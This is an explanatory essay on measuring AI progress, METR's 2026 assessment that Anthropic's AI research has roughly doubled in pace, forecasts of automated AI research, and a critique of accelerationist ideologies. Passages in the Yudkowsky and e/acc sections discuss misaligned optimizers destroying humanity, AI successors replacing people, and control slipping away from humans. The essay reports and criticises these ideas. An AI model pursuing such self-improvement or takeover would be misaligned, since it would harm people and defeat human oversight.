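METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software chores that take a person a second to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours, and measured difficulty by the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a one-hour horizon fails half of the test tasks that take an expert an hour. It may do much worse on messier work outside the test.

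In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR had originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It had also suspected that growth sped up from 2024 but had only six data points to support this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update. After adding more models and longer tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

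In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks couldn't support reliable estimates above that. The measure therefore can no longer show whether the best models are improving faster than before.

The time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR first tested Opus 4.5, it found a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. An AI doing research without supervision would need a success rate closer to 80% than 50%.

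Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no such ceiling, because it combines results from many benchmark tests and can add harder ones as models improve. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. After April 2024, progress sped up by about 90%, to roughly 15 points a year, and has stayed near that rate.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with earlier models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast on three measures of ability, while a fourth showed no acceleration. Developers made several changes in the same few months, including using more computing power on each answer, so Epoch could not attribute the faster improvement to reasoning alone.

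AI labour can't explain much of this first acceleration. Anthropic says that before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its software. Progress can evidently speed up because people find a better method, without AI improving itself in a loop.

Claude's part in the work has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. It also estimates, using ratings made by its own models, that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Many other curves fit the two published figures. A straight line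 through them reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028, while a standard S-curve passes 50% by about October 2026.

Nor does a larger share of the work translate directly into speed. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise in code output would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Suppose that before AI they spent half their time on code, and that output depends equally on code and on everything else. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies what a researcher achieves by

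8^0.5 = 2.83

Other standard formulas gave between 2.75 and 2.91, or between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI mostly speeds up the less important code. METR also gave reasons why new code may be worth less than old code, such as AI's tendency to write more lines than needed.

If extra research effort partly duplicates existing effort, as in Jones's model, the pace of research would rise by less than the increase in labour. With λ at 0.7, a 2.83-fold increase in research labour makes progress about 2.1 times as fast. That is close to what METR later found inside the company, but the inputs are so uncertain that the agreement may be luck.

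### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic uses its best models for research before it releases them, so public data can miss a recent acceleration. METR staff studied the unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

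The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data that Anthropic shared:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- records of training efficiency and of the computing power that went into each area of training;
- staff numbers, and which people the company credited with which advances;
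- counts of code, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team;
- about 15 interviews with staff, which excluded some especially sensitive topics.

The models included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

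METR's central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

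METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the early growth rate was unusually low. If Anthropic had really been progressing a third faster before October 2025 than its scores suggest, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4. Another reason is that AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved most. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

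To work out how much of the faster pace was due to AI, METR first considered whether more computing power could explain it. Anthropic trains with more computing power every year, so this could explain a faster pace only if the company had begun adding computing power faster. METR had the figures and was confident that this was not the cause.

That leaves several other possible causes, including extra staff and new methods that people devised. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps ≈80%". If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its former level, and the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times.

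METR itself used the word "guess", and the direct evidence for AI's share is much weaker than the evidence about computing power. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not mean an equal gain for the whole company.

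METR had reason to be wary of self-reported gains, because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Outside the company, a METR survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in *Featured Research*, found that they typically thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted that the true gain was so large.

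Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on the missing material. It acknowledges that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Nobody outside the two organisations can rerun the analysis of computing power or examine the case for 80%.

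Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full, he said explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster. That worry is reasonable, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

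The comparison with Anthropic's own statements makes it less likely that METR simply repeated what the company wanted to hear. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

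METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Has the loop started?

AI is probably speeding up its own progress in a weak sense. It now seems to be helping Anthropic build better AI noticeably faster, but people still direct the work. Anthropic staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in judging which goals to pursue.

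A single doubling of the pace is also compatible with any of the growth curves. Runaway progress requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve, and one jump can't show that it will. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final view.

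Several writers had reached more sceptical conclusions weeks earlier. The technologist Ramez Naam made his case in September 2026 on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. He argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that returns to research diminish, and that acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

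METR's report makes that last claim out of date, at least for Anthropic. Naam's claim still fits the public record reasonably well, because Epoch's index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, but that record did not include the newest internal models. His reading of the task data holds up better. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed a person to intervene, and METR also found that AI was mostly assisting people.

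The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but argue that each further unit of progress has needed more research spending than the last. Using a model of self-improvement, they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's report doesn't refute their argument, since in Jones's model progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. METR did report a lack of strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is some evidence against the more pessimistic estimates, but outsiders can't see most of what that finding is based on.

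In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback from AI to its own development "not currently strong enough" for runaway progress. That judgment also still holds, because feedback can double the pace of research and still be too weak to sustain runaway progress. However, it now matters more that they were judging only the feedback at that time.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling of pace. Mowshowitz reports its estimate of the speedup as at least 1.5 times. The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own estimate of 1.9 was higher because it had added newer, unreleased models. METR's estimate supersedes the card's, but caution is still justified because the lower end of METR's interval is also 1.5, and a few new models at the end of a short series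 can change its slope considerably.

Anthropic's earlier results show how easily this happens. The company's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on AECI when Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only one point above the same trend. That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating, since Mythos was a single data point and might have reflected an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's access to later models and to the compute records removes much of that doubt.

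The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the remaining human role to disappear quickly. He notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that one recently solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence, wide knowledge and practice on problems whose answers can be checked. An automated researcher that works day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about fifty times as much each week.

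The comparison leaves out how much computing power it takes to check a result. Checking a formal proof often takes little, but AI researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works. Patel's automated researchers could therefore still run short of computing power for experiments.

### Forecasts after the report

Informed forecasts made before November 2026 differed by decades. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about AGI, which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave 2050 and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 2047. In July, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI"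 by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, since a system could take over AI research without matching the best lawyers and accountants.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply revised its forecasts after METR's report. Its members distinguish a *superhuman AI researcher*, which could take over AI research, from a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz recounts in a later post that Eli Lifland moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows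 development by much.

The project calculates that METR's figures put the acceleration five months ahead of the project's own scenario, which many readers had considered extreme. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, had put the chance of trends speeding up as they have at only about 4%. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also now expects very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%.

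The AI Futures Project names the METR report as the biggest influence on its forecasts, so an error in METR's estimate would affect them too. It would therefore be a mistake to count these revisions as several new pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz complains that people should have updated their views months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same trend. He has a point, but the companies had a stake in the answer, so an outside assessment is worth more, even with most of its evidence removed.

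The older surveys now look too slow to me only if one accepts that AI research is the decisive task.

A system that could do it extremely well might still take years to learn the rest of the work people do, or to be allowed to do that work.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on that gap in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, which would give institutions time to adjust.

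Much of the evidence from 2026 fits their account. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. In an August 2026 McKinsey survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Even in programming, where AI is strongest, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Shuo Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

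Other figures fit less well. An increase from 27% to 40% in a year is fast for large companies, and OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to over $40 billion in August 2026. Slow early adoption may also be a poor guide to later adoption. Citing research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, Smith argues on Noahpinion that firms tend to adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and that the local gains then come quickly. If he is right, adoption could look ordinary for years and then speed up in one industry after another.

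An intelligence explosion wouldn't need wide adoption, which is the harder problem for the normal-technology view. It could begin inside a few companies that build AI, already use it to write most of their code, and can use it for more without any customer's permission. Hospitals, courts and small businesses could go on adopting AI slowly while those companies' models improved faster each year. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that models still have to learn from experience in the world before they become useful there, and that benchmark scores overstate practical ability. METR's finding doesn't refute either point, because it concerns well-specified tasks. The adoption figures are therefore good evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy in 2026, but they are weak evidence about how fast AI research will go in 2027.

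## Who wants superintelligence soon, and why?

Not everyone who expects superintelligence soon wants it soon. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, but he would much rather it took longer. Other people want superintelligence as soon as possible, though they disagree about why and about what should happen to humans afterwards.

### The first singularitarians

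As a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed one of Vinge's books from a library and read that history would reach "a kind of singularity". He recalls in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in a mailing-list post, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which gave the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

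Ten days later, in an email titled *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave a short version of the argument. Computing power doubles every eighteen months. Once computers do the research themselves, the doublings speed up as in Solomonoff's model, and computing power becomes infinite after three years. To estimate the date, Yudkowsky assumed that a brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that the computers of 1996 performed 10^12. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years, and the final three years put the date at roughly 2025. He called these arguments "actually totally implausible" in the same email, and the prediction for 2025 did not come true.

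Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Singularitarian Principles* that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can only choose which comes first. He preferred a superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to lead to a very short war across the whole planet, so AI had to be built before then. These reasons for hurrying didn't depend on a particular date.

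Yudkowsky also argued that people would die because of delay. He noted that 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year, and he wanted his four living grandparents to reach the Singularity. He opposed bans even on nanotechnology, because he thought a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would lead to laws against the others. But he supported stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

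Yudkowsky hoped that everyone would keep growing in mind and strength forever, and he didn't consider anyone who wanted this only for themselves a "singularitarian". But his case for building superintelligence quickly didn't depend on people surviving. He wrote that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying while creating something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

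The weak point is Yudkowsky's claim that a later generation would face the same options. If another thirty years of research could improve the chance of a good outcome, we would have to weigh that benefit against the deaths during the delay. In 2000 Yudkowsky didn't think waiting would help much. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical, and he still thought this was probably true.

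In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an institution whose purpose would be to reach the Singularity. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which announced the plan, gave a target date of 2010 if work began soon. Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. By the time of Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

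### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument that convinced him in 1997. If life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so we can ignore that possibility and should act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the machine would kill everybody must believe either that killing everybody is right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, building the machine can't be wrong.

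The step about ignoring meaninglessness works well enough. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nothing matters. If nothing matters, building the machine and not building it are both worth zero, so only the other 60% can affect the decision. The mistake is in the last step, which leaves out a third possibility, that killing everybody is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky assumed that any mind clever enough to work out what it should do would feel bound to do it. But a machine could understand what people mean by "right" and still pursue some other goal.

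Yudkowsky came to see this slowly. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* asked how to design an AI that would act benevolently, but at first he treated such a design as a precaution. He recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he was still unsure whether a superintelligence could devote the whole future to something as pointless as paperclips.

His view changed while he was trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced particular outcomes to happen without any thought. He noticed that human intelligence, natural selection and his imaginary effect all pushed the future into a small part of the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an *optimization process*. An AI that models the effects of its actions and picks the ones that score highest will steer towards whatever the scoring rule rewards, whether or not the rule is a good one. He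 concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

A commenter called Roko objected that some minds, including his own, are not optimization processes of this kind. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't consistently maximize anything. This weakens the inference that every advanced AI will pursue one goal ruthlessly, but it doesn't support the belief that an intelligent machine would be kind.

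Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes having to stop and say "I'm not ready". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied that this was a risky strategy. Making an AI safe would probably take longer than making a powerful one, he argued, so a small group that insisted on safety first was unlikely to finish first, and its work would then probably not affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added to a finished AI, and that the researchers who warned him about losing the race hadn't understood even the basic problems, which looked to him like "automatic killers". Carl Shulman, another commenter, wrote that it can make sense to cut back on precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that people go wrong when they apply this reasoning with a bias in their own favour.

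Legg's objection is still serious, because a careful developer who loses the race may achieve nothing. But that doesn't mean a faster developer would succeed. Yudkowsky says on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". He became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence at all.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects people to become superintelligent themselves and so avoid being left behind. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that microscopic robots will connect the upper layers of the brain to outside computers during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold.

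He also expects AI to speed up medicine so much that people who look after their health reach *longevity escape velocity* in the early 2030s. Beyond that point, medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. If medicine adds half a year every year, someone with 20 years left lives for another 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40 years. If it adds nine tenths of a year, they live for another 200 years, and if it adds a full year, only accidents limit their lifespan. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to want AI built quickly, because people who die just before the threshold miss the much longer lives they could have had.

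Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by about three months a year since 1840, and for much of that time the main cause was that fewer children died. Kurzweil needs it to rise by a year every year, four times as fast, for people who are already old. He can fairly reply that he is predicting a break with past medicine, but that means he can't use past medicine as evidence for his prediction.

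A chapter of his book covers the dangers of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and AI. He recognises that people may misuse AI, that developers may give a system the wrong goal, and that a system may learn a goal its developers didn't intend. He is still cautiously optimistic because he expects AI to strengthen our defences as well as the threats, and he wants access to it spread widely so that it reflects the values of humanity as a whole.

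The main difficulty is that, by Kurzweil's own dates, machines match people in 2029, before the brain connections arrive. AI would probably help design the tiny robots, and it would run the part of each person's mind that sat in a data centre. People would therefore need AI they could trust before merging with it, because merging would give it direct access to their brains.

Kurzweil argues that AI is growing out of an economy people already run, rather than arriving as an invader, and that the many people who use it can correct it as they go. This is a good reason to expect people to influence the early systems, but a weaker reason to expect that influence to last once the systems are more capable than the people correcting them.

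In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz doubts that merging with machines would have much point. For a while after computers overtook people at chess, a human and a program working together could beat a program alone, but the programs improved until the human added nothing. Kurzweil could reply that an enlarged mind is different from a player who consults a machine. But if people expand their intelligence a millionfold, the machine part does nearly all of the thinking, and it is unclear whether the person has survived or been replaced by a very capable successor.

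### Does physics tell us to accelerate?

Some people would be content with the successor. *Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the movement its physics. Beff Jezos was a pseudonym, and in 2023 *Forbes* identified the writer as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. His notes are a loose list of points, but the central argument is roughly this:

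1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, which in practice mostly means waste heat.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are successively better ways of doing this, and technology driven by markets will take the process much further.
3. We ought to help along what physics favours.
4. So we ought to speed up technology, including AI, and shouldn't try to control it from the top.

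The first premise relies on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who built on a theorem of Gavin Crooks. The theorem compares a microscopic process with the same process run backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is a physical constant. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards, so processes that produce a lot of entropy rarely reverse. In England's analysis, the relative likelihood of two outcomes also depends on how much energy each one stores and how easily the system could return from it, so the outcome with the most entropy isn't necessarily the most likely.

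Entropy is also a poor measure of civilisation. The Earth sends almost all the sunlight it absorbs back into space as heat, whether or not anyone lives here, and a field of black lava can absorb more sunlight than a field of wheat. A star has no intelligence, yet it produces vastly more entropy than humanity does.

Even if the physics were right, the third premise would not follow from it, because a fact about what tends to happen doesn't settle what anyone should do. A reader commenting on the notes illustrated this by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. Nature does tend that way, and we fight it whenever we can. Verdon's conclusion has another problem, because our help is unnecessary if physics guarantees the outcome, and otherwise we need some other reason to prefer it.

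Verdon could also appeal to his wish for life and intelligence to last, which he argues they can do only by spreading to new sources of energy beyond the solar system. Many people share that wish, and it makes a much better third premise than the "will of the universe". But it supports maximum speed only if going fast makes life and intelligence more likely to last, which people who worry about extinction deny.

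Verdon's argument for markets can be made without the thermodynamics. Planners work from simple models and incomplete information, and a central authority's mistakes affect everyone. When people compete, they try many things at once, and what works survives. Verdon cites a theorem of the biologist R. A. Fisher, which he reads as a rule that average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness. Suppose half of an economy's firms grow by 2% a year and half by 6%. The average is 4% and the variance is 0.0004, so the average growth rate starts to rise by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms take over. If all the firms grew by 4%, the average would stay at 4%.

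This is a reasonable case against heavy central control of most technologies, because somebody survives each failure. When a bad firm goes bankrupt, the others carry on, but selection can't correct a mistake that kills everyone. "Fitness" is also a measure only of growth, not of value to people. Verdon would reply that a single authority over AI could fail just as badly, and he is right that such an authority would be dangerous.

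### Successors without us

Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He calls himself a post-humanist and compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. He adds that humans would never have existed if every species had feared its own evolutionary descendants. That is true, but the earlier species didn't choose to be replaced, and it is hard to see why they should have. Yudkowsky accepted a similar position in 2000, but he considered replacement much worse than human survival.

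Such successors might not be conscious, in which case the universe could fill up with activity that nobody experiences. Verdon says there is no need to worry about this, because conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones. He thinks consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale.

These two claims fit together badly. If enough intelligence always brings consciousness, there will be no highly intelligent zombies to lose the competition. If it doesn't, conscious machines can be expected to win only if consciousness gives them a practical advantage that an unconscious machine couldn't get in another way. Some scientists think consciousness has a function in the brain, such as making information available to many mental processes at once. But engineers might build a machine that shares information just as widely and feels nothing, and nobody knows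 how to tell whether a machine feels anything. Even if conscious machines had an advantage, the first unconscious ones might take over before any conscious rivals appeared.

In a footnote, Verdon credits the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher whose 1990s writings helped found accelerationism. Verdon's name for the endpoint, "technocapital singularity", is also Land's phrase. Land described capital and machines as a process that uses people and eventually dispenses with them, and he seemed to relish the prospect. Verdon keeps much of this description but presents the process as the growth of civilisation. He doesn't explain why people should expect to share in that growth if the process doesn't need them.

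### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued that building AI quickly would benefit people. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023) lists Beff Jezos and Nick Land among its "patron saints", and takes from Land the idea of a "techno-capital machine" that produces endless abundance. Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowing of AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

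Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths is a serious argument, even without calling those deaths "murder". The victims of a delayed medicine are real even though nobody can name them, and regulators may well give them too little weight. But Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay. If hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe, it also causes deaths in expectation, and one can't tell which total is larger without estimating both, as Nick Bostrom has since tried to do. The manifesto makes no such estimate, and it lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas.

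It is also unclear how many deaths more intelligence would prevent. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year although cheap nets and effective drugs exist, because the hard part is getting them to people. A government could also limit the most powerful general systems while leaving specialised medical ones alone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps drug researchers but couldn't run a company or write a computer virus.

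Andreessen's supporters have two replies. General systems may turn out to be the best medical researchers, in which case limiting them would slow medicine. And rules rarely stay as narrow as their authors intend, which Yudkowsky also feared in 2000. Both replies are plausible, but they imply that the harm from a slowdown depends on which systems it covers and how long it lasts, whereas Andreessen's manifesto condemns any slowdown.

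### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman shares much of this optimism but also considers safety. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that life felt much less strange than expected. He thought the least likely scientific breakthroughs were already behind us. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. The first prediction looks correct now that a model has solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

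Altman describes several self-reinforcing loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Profits from AI pay for more data centres. Later, robots could mine, drive and run factories to make more robots, and the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before.

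Altman thinks people will cope because they always have, and because the change will come gradually along a smooth curve. But the curve could be very steep, since he also imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. At those rates, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 or 480 years of research at the old pace. He doesn't explain how institutions that need years to pass a law would keep up.

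Mowshowitz goes further and argues that past experience is a bad guide to how people will adapt to AI. People adapted to earlier machines by moving to work that the machines couldn't do, but if AI is better at everything, it will be better at the new jobs too. He adds that people can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they live on. Altman had written that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did those things in 1000 BCE, so this amounts to predicting that they will be alive.

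Altman's partial answer on jobs is that humans are built to care about what other humans think and do, and don't care much about machines. Chess supports this, since people still watch human players even though computers are far stronger. But this preference protects only work whose value depends on a person doing it, and it gives those workers no say over what machines do elsewhere.

Altman suggests first solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably works towards what people collectively want in the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling against their own considered wishes. He suggests then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society.

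Mowshowitz objects that the first step states the problem without offering a method for solving it, and that the two steps conflict. An AI that gives its users great freedom will sometimes act against what humanity collectively wants, and preventing this requires it to sometimes refuse its users. If power is spread among billions of users with superintelligent agents, competition may push them to hand over more and more decisions until people have little control left. If power isn't spread, whoever holds it has to give it up voluntarily, which has seldom happened.

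Altman answers the conflict between the steps with "broad limits," which are a sensible start. Most societies already combine freedom with limits, but they can enforce those limits because no citizen is vastly more capable than the police. Altman also leaves the choice of limits to a future public conversation. The larger gap is that he puts alignment before wide access without giving a test for when alignment is solved or promising that anyone will wait until it is.

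### Is it all one ideology?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, reject the whole debate about how fast to build AGI. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that the people racing to build it and the people warning that it could kill everyone belong to one family of movements. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and remaking it), Rationalism (the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing), effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

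Gebru and Torres say these movements promise a utopia, or warn of an apocalypse, and so draw money and attention away from harms that AI companies are causing now. Those harms include biased systems, the use of people's work without payment, and poorly paid labour. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

The account of these movements' shared origins is partly right. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that singularitarianism inherited its ideas from transhumanism and Extropianism, and he subscribed to the Extropians' mailing list. But movements with shared origins can have opposing goals, so we can't predict what Verdon or Yudkowsky will do from a label that covers both. Verdon wants to speed up the development of superintelligence, which Yudkowsky wants to prevent, and Verdon's notes attack the "anti-AGI factions"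 of effective altruism. Most modern transhumanists also want enhancement to be an individual choice, whereas the eugenicists relied heavily on coercion. Gebru and Torres nevertheless think that ideas about better and worse kinds of people survive in the newer movements.

The origin of a forecast also doesn't show whether it is true. Whether AI is speeding up AI research doesn't depend on what Huxley believed, and the way to find out is to look at measurements like METR's.

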